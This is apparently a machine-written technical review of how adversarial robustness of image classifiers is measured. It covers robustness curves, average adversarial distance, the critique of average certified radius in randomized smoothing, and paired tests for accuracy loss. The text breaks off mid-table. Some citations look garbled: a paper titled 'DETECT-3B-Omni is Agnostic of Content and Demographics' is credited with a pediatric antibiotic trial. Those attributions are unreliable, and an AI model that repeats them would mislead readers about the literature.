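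*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides each model's accuracy curve by its accuracy on unaltered inputs, so that every curve starts at 1. The area under the curve is then the average distance over correctly classified inputs only, which can rise when a model gets worse. In the first section's example with five inputs, if the model also misclassified the input whose distance is 0.20, this average would rise from 0.30 to 0.33, while the average with errors counted as zero would fall from 0.24 to 0.20.

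Counting errors as zero does not stop distance from making up for lost accuracy, though. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) measures the area between a classifier's curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier. If the curve falls steadily, this area is about

S(A − N)/2,

where A is the test accuracy, N is the naive classifier's accuracy and S is the size of change at which the model does no better than the naive one. For a network with 68.4% accuracy on a ten-class problem and S of about 0.07, the formula gives 0.0204, and the measured area was 0.0197. By the same formula, a network with 90% accuracy would get the same score with S at only 0.051. So the area alone cannot show whether a model has good accuracy or long distances.

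McCoppin and colleagues deal with this by setting a minimum useful accuracy and counting the area only up to the size at which robust accuracy drops below it. With a minimum of 70%, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.1, which reverses their order. With a minimum of 50% or less, B is back at 0.6. The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which McCoppin and colleagues say should come from the costs and benefits of the application. (Their default for ten classes is 25%.)

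McCoppin and colleagues also found the pattern in trained networks. With a minimum accuracy of 70%, a network adversarially trained on L2 changes of up to 0.5 scored higher than networks trained on larger changes. Training on larger changes had improved robustness to large changes but reduced it to small ones. They note that this would have counted as an improvement under the measure based on the whole area above a naive classifier.

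### Crossing curves on real models

Crossing curves are common among published models. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) tests small CIFAR-10 networks trained in five ways. The table gives their robust accuracy at three L-infinity perturbation sizes, all within the range researchers normally use for this dataset.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
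|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with a margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for L1 and L-infinity together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training gives the best result at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255, so a paper that tested only one size could have presented it as the best or the worst. Risse and colleagues found that, of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single size and only 5 looked at sizes extensively.

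The robustness curves of two classifiers with equal test accuracy can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite, disjoint sets of perturbation sizes, there are two classifiers with perfect accuracy on the same data, one of which is more robust at every size in the first set and less robust at every size in the second. Their proof uses one-dimensional data, so crossings do not require complicated networks.

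The shape of a curve can also show that a model has adapted to the test, which neither a single robust accuracy figure nor an average can show. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), the curves of models trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 0.1 bend at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the boundary just past the size of change used for evaluation.

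Scionis and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, measuring each on 1,000 images with a combination of minimum-norm attacks. They ranked the models with a "Defense Optimality Index". For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved, much as AttackBench takes the smallest change that any attack found. These distances describe an imaginary best model, whose curve is called the defense frontier. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

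The index divides each model's average adversarial distance by the same number for the whole pool, so it ranks the models in the same order as their averages. Adding a model that raises the frontier lowers the other models' scores but doesn't change their order. The index also indicates how much room is left for improvement. On CIFAR-10 in L2, the top model scored 82.0%, so its average was 18% below what the pool achieved with the best model for each image.

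The same results include a real pair like models A and B. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together, has an L2 index of 60.4%. Another, trained against L-infinity changes alone, has an index of 59.5%, so the multi-norm model has a slightly larger average L2 distance. But at 0.5, the standard size for L2 benchmarks on this dataset, the multi-norm model's robust accuracy is 58.9%, compared with 70.3% for the L-infinity model. Their robust accuracy curves cross at a larger size.

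Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at ten perturbation sizes to see how much a model's ranking depends on the size chosen. On CIFAR-10 in L2, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places. On ImageNet in L-infinity, all ten moved at least two. Some of these moves probably mean little, because tiny differences can change the order at sizes where most models have almost no robust accuracy left. In L-infinity, the researchers saw only one pair of models change order beyond the standard benchmark size, so most of the reordering in that norm must happen at smaller sizes.

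Ranking models by area avoids choosing one size of change, because the area averages over all sizes. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a model is more robust to small changes or large ones, and they advise users to consider which sizes matter for their purpose.

Whole curves can also save work. More attack queries can only lower a measured curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries per image is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the new model will still be behind after 12,000 queries of its own, so there is no need to continue. (This settles the comparison at that budget. A stronger attack could still lower the established model's curve.)

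### Choice of norm and scale

Changing the norm can change the ranking even for linear classifiers. The linear classifier in the first section, with weights (3, 4) and a score of 2, had a distance of 0.4 in L2 and about 0.29 in L-infinity. A classifier with weights (5, 0) and the same score has a distance of 0.4 in both. The two tie in L2, but the second is more robust in L-infinity. Risse and colleagues show that, for a single linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or shrinks the curve along the size axis. The amount differs between classifiers, so curves that cross in one norm may not cross in another.

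Trained networks can rank very differently from one norm to another. In the rankings of Scionis and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 model with the largest average L-infinity distance, which was trained against L-infinity changes, came 16th of 20 in L2, 14th in L1 and 13th in L0. A model trained against L1 changes came first in L1 and third in both L2 and L0, but 16th in L-infinity. On ImageNet, however, three models ranked near the top in all four norms. A gain in average distance in one norm therefore doesn't establish a gain in the others, which need to be measured separately.

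DeepFool divides each distance by the norm of the input before averaging, which gives more weight to images with smaller norms. Suppose a bright image has an L2 norm of 10 and a dark one has a norm of 5. One model has distances of 0.40 on the bright image and 0.10 on the dark one, and another has 0.20 and 0.25. The first model has the larger plain average, 0.25 against 0.225, but after division it has the smaller one, 0.030 against 0.035. Dividing by the input norm makes sense if a given change matters more in a dark image, but that assumption needs to be justified. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels is safer for comparing models on one dataset, because it divides every distance by the same number.

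To judge whether an average is large, one can compare it with the distance between real images of different classes. Fawzi and colleagues used the average distance from a training image to one of the opposite class as a baseline, and called a classifier non-robust if its average adversarial distance was far smaller. Risse and colleagues list the shortest distances they found between images of different classes, using 10,000 images from each dataset:

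| Dataset | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.03 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.61 | 0.27 |
| German traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.07 |

An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is small for handwritten digits but larger than the distance between some images of different traffic signs. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Siedel and colleagues found average distances of about 4% (in L2) and 2% (in L-infinity) of the shortest distances between classes, so even a tenfold increase would leave them at less than half of those shortest distances.

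### Randomized smoothing and average certified radius

Researchers also average certified radii, and this average has received the most detailed criticism. Most of the debate concerns randomized smoothing, which can certify an L2 radius for networks of any size.

Smoothing builds a new classifier out of an existing one, called the base network. To classify an image, it makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The base network classifies each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier gives the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that the base network gives this answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a distance of

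R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula is easiest to understand when a flat boundary at distance D from the image separates two classes. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it more than D toward the boundary, so p_A = Φ(D/σ) and R is exactly D. For boundaries of other shapes, R is a lower bound.

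It can be a loose one. The formula assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival class, so it gives no radius at all when p_A is below one half. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, describe a version that uses the runner-up's probability p_B:

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2, this gives a radius of 0.29σ. But it requires reliable limits on several probabilities at once.

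No one can compute p_A exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from N noisy copies of the image, with a probability of at most α that the bound is too high. Even if all N copies get the same answer, the bound is α^(1/N) rather than 1. With the usual settings of N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, that is 0.99993, which limits the certified radius of any image to 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is.

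*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the average certified radius to make models easier to compare. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r, so one model can be better at some values of r and worse at others. The average certified radius counts misclassified inputs as zero, so it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r.

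A method can have a higher average certified radius than another and still have lower certified accuracy at some radii. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Zhai's training method had an average of 0.556, and an earlier method based on adversarial training had 0.538. Zhai's method had higher certified accuracy at radii up to 0.5, but at 0.75 it had 43% and the earlier method had 47%.

More noise increases some radii but causes more errors, which count as zero, so the average does not automatically rise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) therefore defends the average on the ground that it also reflects accuracy. But the larger radii can outweigh the added errors. Sun, Mao and colleagues report in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the average of an ordinary noise-trained CIFAR-10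 model from 0.486 to 0.562, while its test accuracy fell from 81.3% to 68.7%.

### The case against average certified radius

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the average certified radius to evaluate smoothing. They reviewed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customised the base model and claimed to beat the previous best. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average alone and did not achieve higher certified accuracy at every radius.

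Their theorem concerns a classifier that gives every input the same answer. With enough noisy copies, its average certified radius can exceed any number M. The proof is short. If there are K classes, at least 1/K of the inputs belong to the most common one, and a classifier that always chooses that class has p_A = 1 on all of them. Its average is therefore at least

(σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

which grows without limit as N increases. To exceed M, N must be greater than log α / log Φ(MK/σ).

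The average grows extremely slowly as the number of copies per image increases. With two equal classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, an average of 1 takes about 300 copies per image, an average of 2 takes about 218,000, and an average of 3 takes 7 billion. On CIFAR-10, with ten equal classes and the usual settings, the constant classifier would have an average of only 0.38σ, lower than that of any trained model in Sun's tables. So the theorem shows a flaw in the definition but does not explain the published rankings.

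Attack-based averages share this flaw, and there it does not even depend on N. Requiring unchanged test accuracy rules this case out.

Sun and colleagues also show that the number of noisy copies can decide which model ranks higher. They compare the constant classifier, on two equal classes, with a classifier that has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the averages are:

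| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average adversarial distance, even though it misclassifies half of the inputs and the other classifier misclassifies none. The other classifier's average cannot exceed 1.28.

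These reversals depend on how smoothing computes its radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a general method for estimating how far the average drops when smoothing uses fewer noisy copies. The drop depends on how p_A is distributed over the dataset. Attack-based averages also depend on a computing budget, but more queries make those distances smaller, and the effect on rankings may be slight. When Scionis and colleagues raised their budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, the order of the models stayed the same in six of eight combinations of norm and dataset and changed only slightly in the other two.

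Another objection is that easy inputs dominate the average. Sun and colleagues call an input easy if p_A for the correct class is above 0.5 and hard if it is below. At the usual settings, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, the same gain as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. By the formula for R, the same small increase in p_A adds about 1,000 times as much radius at 0.9999 as just above 0.5, and it adds nothing below 0.5.

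The factor of 1,000 is specific to smoothing and comes from converting probability into distance. Far from a boundary, p_A is so close to 1 that even a large increase in distance hardly changes it. Delattre and colleagues note that a radius based on a limit to the network's steepness grows only in proportion to the probability. Attack-based averages don't convert probability into distance, and every unit of distance counts equally. They still have the milder problem seen in model B, where large gains on inputs that are already robust can outweigh losses on the others.

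Sun and colleagues found this pattern in trained models too. Compared with a model trained only on noisy images, models from newer methods had more test images with p_A near 1, but also more with p_A near 0. The newer methods also put relatively more weight on easy images during training. In noise-only training at σ = 0.5, the average gradient from easy images was 0.45 times as large as that from hard images. In CAT-RS, the existing method with the highest average, it was 4.28 times as large.

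The table compares these two with Sun's own method on CIFAR-10, again at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Average certified radius | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.25 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun's method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. But test accuracy fell by more than nine percentage points while the average rose by 35%.

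The baseline also affects whether accuracy appears to fall. Zhai and colleagues reported 81% accuracy for their method at σ = 0.25 and 75% for noise-only training. Sun and colleagues measured the reverse order, with 78.7% for Zhai's method and 81.3% for noise-only training. Their noise-only baseline used four noisy copies of each training image, which probably made it stronger.

### Training without the hard images

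Sun and colleagues tested whether a focus on easy images could by itself produce a high average by building a training method that neglects the hard ones. The method starts with noise-only training. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data, it permanently removes every training image whose p_A is below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. It then trains more often on images with large certified radii. Because random noise rarely causes errors on easy images, it also replaces some of that noise with noise of the same length that makes the base network fail.

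On CIFAR-10, the complete method achieved averages of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. The lead at σ = 0.25 is not reliable, since three repeated runs averaged 0.561, but the lead at σ = 1.0 is clear. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting step achieved 85% to 97% of the best existing methods' improvement over noise-only training.

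Removing the hard images had a milder effect by itself than the paper's argument might suggest. These are the results for that step alone, measured on the full CIFAR-10 test set:

| Noise level σ | Training images kept | Average certified radius | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.486 → 0.515 | 81.3% → 81.2% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.525 → 0.627 | 65.7% → 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 58% | 0.534 → 0.665 | 51.5% → 46.8% |

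At the two lower noise levels, the average rose with essentially no loss of accuracy, and certified accuracy improved at every radius the model could certify. The apparent gain in accuracy at σ = 0.5 may not be real, because the baseline is weaker here than in the main comparison, where it had 68.7% accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell only at σ = 1.0, where the method discarded 42% of the training images. At the lower noise levels, most of the complete method's loss of accuracy appeared when the specially chosen noise was added.

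This objection also applies to attack-based averages. By definition, an average distance can rise even when a training method does worse on difficult inputs. Requiring no loss of test accuracy rules this out if those inputs become errors, but not if they stay correct and move closer to the boundary.

### What to report instead

For smoothing, Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from many noisy copies of each input, such as 100,000. One model then counts as better than another only if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its inputs has a p_A of at least p.

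Other researchers can use the distribution to work out certified accuracy for any number of noisy copies without running the network again. Suppose someone wants a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, but can run only 100 copies per image and accepts α = 0.01. An image then needs a p_A of at least 0.81. In Sun's model, 31.6% of the test images reach that level, so that is the expected certified accuracy. If the number of copies and α are fixed in advance, Sun and colleagues instead recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels.

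Many comparisons will then have no overall winner. At σ = 0.5, Sun's model has the highest average of the seven tested, but it is the worst of them for values of p_A below 0.75. In other comparisons, one method is better throughout the range, as CAT-RS is against two of the older methods at σ = 0.25.

For attack-based measurements, the equivalent is the full robustness curve or a list of the distance for each test image. Readers can use that list to compute the mean, the percentiles and the robust accuracy at any perturbation size. If two models were tested on the same images, comparing their lists also shows which images lost distance when the average rose.

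## What counts as no significant loss of accuracy?

A training method can raise the average adversarial distance while making the model less accurate, so researchers who use this measure also set a condition on accuracy. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, count a training penalty as successful if the average distance rises "without a significant drop in test accuracy". Their formal goal is stricter, which is to maximize a network's smallest adversarial distance while keeping its accuracy at or above a fixed minimum. The criterion for their experiments sets no minimum, so whether a penalty succeeds depends on how large a drop counts as significant.

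Yang and colleagues illustrate the need for a condition on accuracy with a drawing of two classes of points. One boundary in the drawing misclassifies half the points but lies far from all the points it classifies correctly. The extreme case is the constant classifier that Sun and colleagues used to argue against the average certified radius.

### How errors affect the average

Suppose model A classifies ten inputs correctly, eight at a distance of 1 from its decision boundary and two at 0.1. Its average distance is 0.82 under every convention, because it makes no errors. Model B is the same except that it misclassifies the two vulnerable inputs, which each lie 0.5 beyond its boundary. Its accuracy is 80%, compared with 100% for model A.

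| Treatment of errors | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.82 | 8/8 = 1.00 | +22% |
| Measure the distance to any change of answer | 0.82 | (8 + 1)/10 = 0.90 | +10% |
| Count them as zero | 0.82 | (8 + 0)/10 = 0.80 | −2% |
| Give them negative distances | 0.82 | (8 − 1)/10 = 0.70 | −15% |

B is no more robust than A on any input that B classifies correctly, but two of the four conventions show a clear improvement. Averaging over only the eight inputs that both models classify correctly gives 1.0 for each model, which correctly shows no change.

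Yang and colleagues attack only correctly classified images, so their average excludes errors. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, give each error a distance of zero. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, give each misclassified input a negative margin but average the absolute values, so B would score 0.9 rather than 0.7. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) also defines signed distances, but its main analysis ignores misclassified training points.

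Counting errors as zero ranks A and B correctly here, but only by a small margin. If B's other eight distances were 1.05 instead of 1, its average would be 0.84, which is higher than A's. Counting errors as negative distances penalises them more heavily, but large enough gains elsewhere can still outweigh them. Accuracy therefore needs a separate check whichever convention is used.

Two models with equal accuracy may also have leave-out averages that cover different inputs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared language models with versions compressed to save memory, question by question. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

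### Three meanings of "significant"

A "significant" loss may be one that is statistically detectable, one large enough to matter, or one the author doesn't regard as small.

A loss is statistically detectable if a difference at least that large would rarely arise by chance between two equally accurate models. The probability of such a difference is called the p-value, and the usual threshold is a p-value below 5%. Whether a loss is detectable depends heavily on the number of test items. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a memory-saving version of a large language model on about 20,000 questions and detected a loss of only 0.29 percentage points, which many users would accept.

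With few test items, by contrast, even a large drop in accuracy can be "not significant". Suppose a baseline classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and a new model 90. The new model gets seven images wrong that the baseline got right, and two right that the baseline got wrong. The p-value is 18%, so the five-point drop is not significant. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a result like this could mean either that the two methods are equivalent or that the test is too small to tell them apart. Failing to detect a loss is therefore not evidence that there is none, and a researcher could pass such a test by using fewer images.

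Singh's audit shows how common the third meaning is. It covered 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as its original, or nearly so. None came with a limit on the acceptable loss set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number that was just the measured result. The wording of Yang's criterion also leaves the acceptable loss unspecified, though the audited claims were not about adversarial robustness.

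### Setting the largest acceptable loss

Medical researchers have a standard way to show that one treatment is not much worse than another. Before they see the data, they choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they will accept. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of losses reasonably compatible with the data. The treatment counts as non-inferior if the whole interval lies below the margin.

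*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The trial allowed the lighter treatment to do worse by a margin of up to 8 percentage points. On the main outcome, the difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, which is within that margin.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof in an ordinary significance test. A small sample gives a wide confidence interval, which makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, whereas it makes "no significant loss" easier to report from an ordinary test.

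*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the approach when a new model has an advantage that the performance measure doesn't capture, such as lower cost. A larger adversarial distance is such an advantage, so the new model doesn't have to be more accurate, just accurate enough for the added robustness to be worth having.

The largest acceptable loss of accuracy should depend on how much harm errors do in the application. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets it at 2 percentage points because its test set of 2,000 items is too small to detect a smaller loss. The paper acknowledges this, but being unable to detect smaller losses is a weak reason to call a loss acceptable. At 95% accuracy, a drop of 2 points means 40% more errors.

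The same number of points matters more as accuracy approaches 100%:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error rate | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0% | 59.5% | 40.0% → 40.5% | 1.25% |
| 95.0% | 94.5% | 5.0% → 5.5% | 10% |
| 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% → 1.0% | 100% |

A half-point margin may be reasonable for photographs but is far too generous for handwritten digits, where good networks make very few errors. It helps to state the loss both in percentage points and as a relative increase in errors. For example, one penalty in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) raised the median L2 distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.13 to 0.22, while test error went from 6.01% to 6.37%. That is a loss of 0.36 points, or 6% more errors.

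### A paired comparison

Suppose a baseline classifies 95.0% of 10,000 test images correctly, and a model trained for larger adversarial distances classifies 94.7% correctly. The measured loss is 0.3 percentage points, or 30 images. The precision of that figure depends on how often one model is right and the other is wrong on the same image.

Call an image "lost" if only the baseline gets it right and "gained" if only the new model does. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. If the models were equally accurate in general, each remaining image would be equally likely to be lost or gained, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the observed imbalance with what coin tosses would produce:

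z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained).

A z above about 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For N test images, an approximate 95% interval for the loss is

(lost − gained)/N ± 1.96 √(lost + gained)/N.

Here are two ways to arrive at the same accuracies:

| | 130 lost, 100 gained | 330 lost, 300 gained |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.30 points | 0.30 points |
| McNemar's z | 1.98 | 1.20 |
| 95% interval for the loss | 0.00 to 0.60 | −0.19 to 0.79 |
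| Passes a margin of 0.5 points | No | No |
| Passes a margin of 1 point | Yes | Yes |

With 130 lost and 100 gained, the loss is borderline statistically significant (the formula gives a p-value of 4.8%, while exact coin-toss probabilities give 5.6%). With 330 lost and 300 gained, it is clearly not significant. An author who relied on significance alone might report a loss in the first case and none in the second. But at this level of confidence, both results rule out a loss of a full point and leave a loss of 0.5 points possible. A statistically significant loss can also be acceptable, so a report should include the measured loss and its interval whether or not the model passes.

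A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of images. In this example, that would give an interval from −0.31 to 0.91, however the models differed. The mistake can change the conclusion. In a case reported by Kübler and colleagues, one version of an eight-billion-parameter language model scored 0.79 points below the original on about 25,000 questions. Pairing the answers by question gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured loss) of 0.19 points, so the loss is clear. Treating the accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 0.44 points, and the loss would just miss the 5% threshold.

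A paired comparison requires each model's result on every image, not just its published accuracy. None of the 16 sources in Singh's audit released these per-image results for the tasks behind its claim.

### Variation between training runs

A random seed determines a neural network's starting weights, the order of its training images and any random alterations to them. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

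At that level of variation, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 0.3 points about 15% of the time. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found more variation with another CIFAR-10 setup and concluded that the seed alone could explain a difference of half a point.

Jordan also found that most of this variation is due to chance on the particular test images. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy on unlimited new data was only 0.033 points. Different seeds produced networks that were almost equally accurate but made different mistakes.

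His figures imply that on about 420 of the 10,000 test images, one of two such networks would be right and the other wrong. That gives McNemar's test a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, nearly the same as the actual variation between pairs of runs. For ordinary, fully trained networks, a paired test on one run of each method therefore accounts for most of the variation due to the random seed.

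That reassurance is limited, because after only four passes through the training data, the standard deviation on new data was 0.52 points, so some networks really were better than others. The standard deviation was also much larger on test images that differed systematically from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs. Jordan's networks used ordinary training, but a new penalty could make training less stable, and the only way to find out is to run it several times.

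The figure of 420 images also shows which margins are realistic. Singh gives a formula for the number of test items a comparison needs. Adapted to a 95% interval, it is

n = p (2.8/m)²,

where p is the share of images that exactly one model gets right and m is the margin as a fraction. This gives the new model an 80% chance of passing if it is truly as accurate as the baseline. With p = 0.042, a margin of 1 point takes about 3,300 images and a margin of 0.5 points takes about 13,200, more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains. If the true loss were 0.3 points, a margin of 0.5 would take about 82,000.

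Researchers often measure adversarial distance on only 1,000 images because strong attacks are slow. Comparing accuracy on the same 1,000 images would support a margin no tighter than about 1.8 points. Researchers can compare accuracy on the whole test set instead, because this takes only one pass through the network per image.

Repeated runs can make smaller margins feasible on the same test set. For each image, take the share of baseline runs that classify it correctly and subtract the share of new-method runs that do. The average of these differences is the estimated loss, and their standard deviation divided by √N is its approximate standard error. With ten runs of each method, the luck of the seed contributes about 0.07 points to the standard error instead of 0.2. Extra runs do not remove the uncertainty from having a limited set of images, which matters if the two methods consistently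 find different images difficult. (This calculation also leaves out any real differences in quality between runs, which were tiny for Jordan's fully trained networks but may not be for others.)

### Tuning on the test set

Choosing the best result after looking at the test set can hide a real loss. Jordan showed this by treating the random seed as a setting to tune. The best seeds gave more than 95% accuracy, with over 10% fewer errors than average. But when he selected the top quarter of runs on one half of the test set, their advantage on the other half was only 0.02 points.

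The same thing happens when researchers try several penalty strengths and keep the one with the highest test accuracy. If ten settings were equally good and varied as much as Jordan's runs, the best would score about 0.23 points above average by chance. Comparing that result with a single run of the baseline could hide most of a 0.3-point loss.

The remedy is to choose all settings, including the baseline's, on separate validation data and use the test set only for the final comparison. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of settings, the sampling of the data and the starting weights all affect results markedly. They say that a strong comparison ideally repeats the whole process, including the tuning, but that the computation required leads researchers to take shortcuts.

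### Choosing the baseline

A weak baseline can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose ordinary training reaches 94.0% with default settings and 95.0% after careful tuning, and a new method reaches 94.5% after careful tuning. The new method loses half a point relative to the tuned baseline, but appears to gain half a point if it is compared with the default one. Something similar happened in the dispute over randomized smoothing in the previous section, where an apparent gain in accuracy became a loss when measured against a stronger noise-only baseline.

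The measured loss of accuracy can depend substantially on the choice of baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially robust models, with several ordinary baselines. The 98 CIFAR-10 models listed for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on record, but only 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with a matching architecture.

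The gap from the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust model, whereas the gap from an ordinary model with the same architecture better reflects the effect of the training method, which is what the accuracy condition concerns. But Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of training new baselines, and for more than half of the 186 models he had to use a related architecture. For models with an exact match, the average gap in the same CIFAR-10 group was 7.9 points. Differences in training data and tuning could still account for part of that gap.

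The best baseline for testing a training method is a new model with the same architecture, training data, length of training and tuning effort, trained without that method. The baseline also needs to stay the same from one study to the next. If each new method may lose half a point of accuracy relative to its predecessor, four methods in a row could each pass the test and together lower accuracy by two points.

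### Losses within one class

Overall accuracy can also hide a loss that falls mainly on one class. Suppose the test set in the comparison with 130 images lost and 100 gained has 1,000 images in each of ten classes. If one class accounts for 40 of the lost images and only 10 of the gained ones, its accuracy has fallen by 3 points. The other nine classes have lost 90 images and gained 90, so their combined accuracy is unchanged. McNemar's z is 1.98 overall but 4.2 for the affected class.

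When ten classes are tested separately, the worst result will often look bad by chance. Kübler and colleagues designed a "max drop" test for a similar situation, in which a language model may have become worse on just one of several benchmarks. The test calculates z for each benchmark, takes the largest, and simulates coin tosses to find how often the largest z would be at least that high if nothing had changed. The same test works for classes.

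In one of their comparisons, a compressed model was only 0.11 points less accurate overall, and the test on all questions together gave a p-value of 21%. The max drop test gave 1.4%, which suggests that the loss was concentrated in one benchmark. (They tested many models, so a single result at that level could still be chance.)

Passing the max drop test does not prove that every class is safe, because the test is designed to detect losses. Proving safety would require a margin for each class, and with 1,000 images per class the margins would have to be fairly wide. Where errors on one class are especially harmful, such as missing a stop sign, it makes sense to set a margin for that class in advance and collect enough test images to check it.

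### A usable criterion

A training method raises the average adversarial distance without a significant loss of accuracy if it meets these conditions:

1. Before looking at the test results, the researchers state the largest loss of accuracy they will accept, give a reason for it, and express it both in percentage points and as an increase in errors. For a CIFAR-10 model with 95% accuracy, this might be 0.5 points, or 10% more errors.
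2. The baseline differs only in the method under test. Both models get the same tuning effort, on validation data.
3. The researchers train each model several times and compare accuracy image by image on the whole test set. The upper end of the 95% interval for the loss is below the stated limit.
4. No class for which the researchers set a separate limit exceeds it, and they report the change in accuracy for every class.
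5. The average distance rises with errors counted as zero, by more than the variation between runs and between test images can explain. It also rises over the images that both models classify correctly.

If the interval for the loss extends past the limit, the accuracy condition remains unproven, even if the measured loss is small. If the whole interval lies above the limit, the method has failed the condition.

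## When does stronger weight decay raise both distance and accuracy?

Stronger weight decay can raise both the average adversarial distance and test accuracy when a model is overfitting. In linear classifiers, accuracy peaks at some strength of weight decay, beyond which it falls while the distance keeps growing. Stronger weight decay can also raise both in small neural networks. In most modern networks, normalisation layers change what weight decay does, and there is much less evidence about its effect on distance.

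### How weight decay changes the boundary

Weight decay moves a linear classifier's boundary only because it acts during training, when the size of the weights affects which boundary has the lowest loss. (The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, averaged over the training images.)

Tanay and Griffin start from the fact that a linear classifier's score is a distance multiplied by the norm of the weights. Let s be an image's signed L2 distance from the boundary, positive if the classifier gets the image right and negative if it gets it wrong. The loss on that image is then

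f(||w|| × s),

where f falls as its input rises. For logistic regression, f(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose one training image is on the correct side of the boundary, 0.4 away, and another is on the wrong side, 0.1 away. The table shows how much the logistic loss on each image falls if the boundary shifts by 0.1 in the direction that reduces that loss.

| Norm of the weights | Correct image | Misclassified image |
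|---|---|---|
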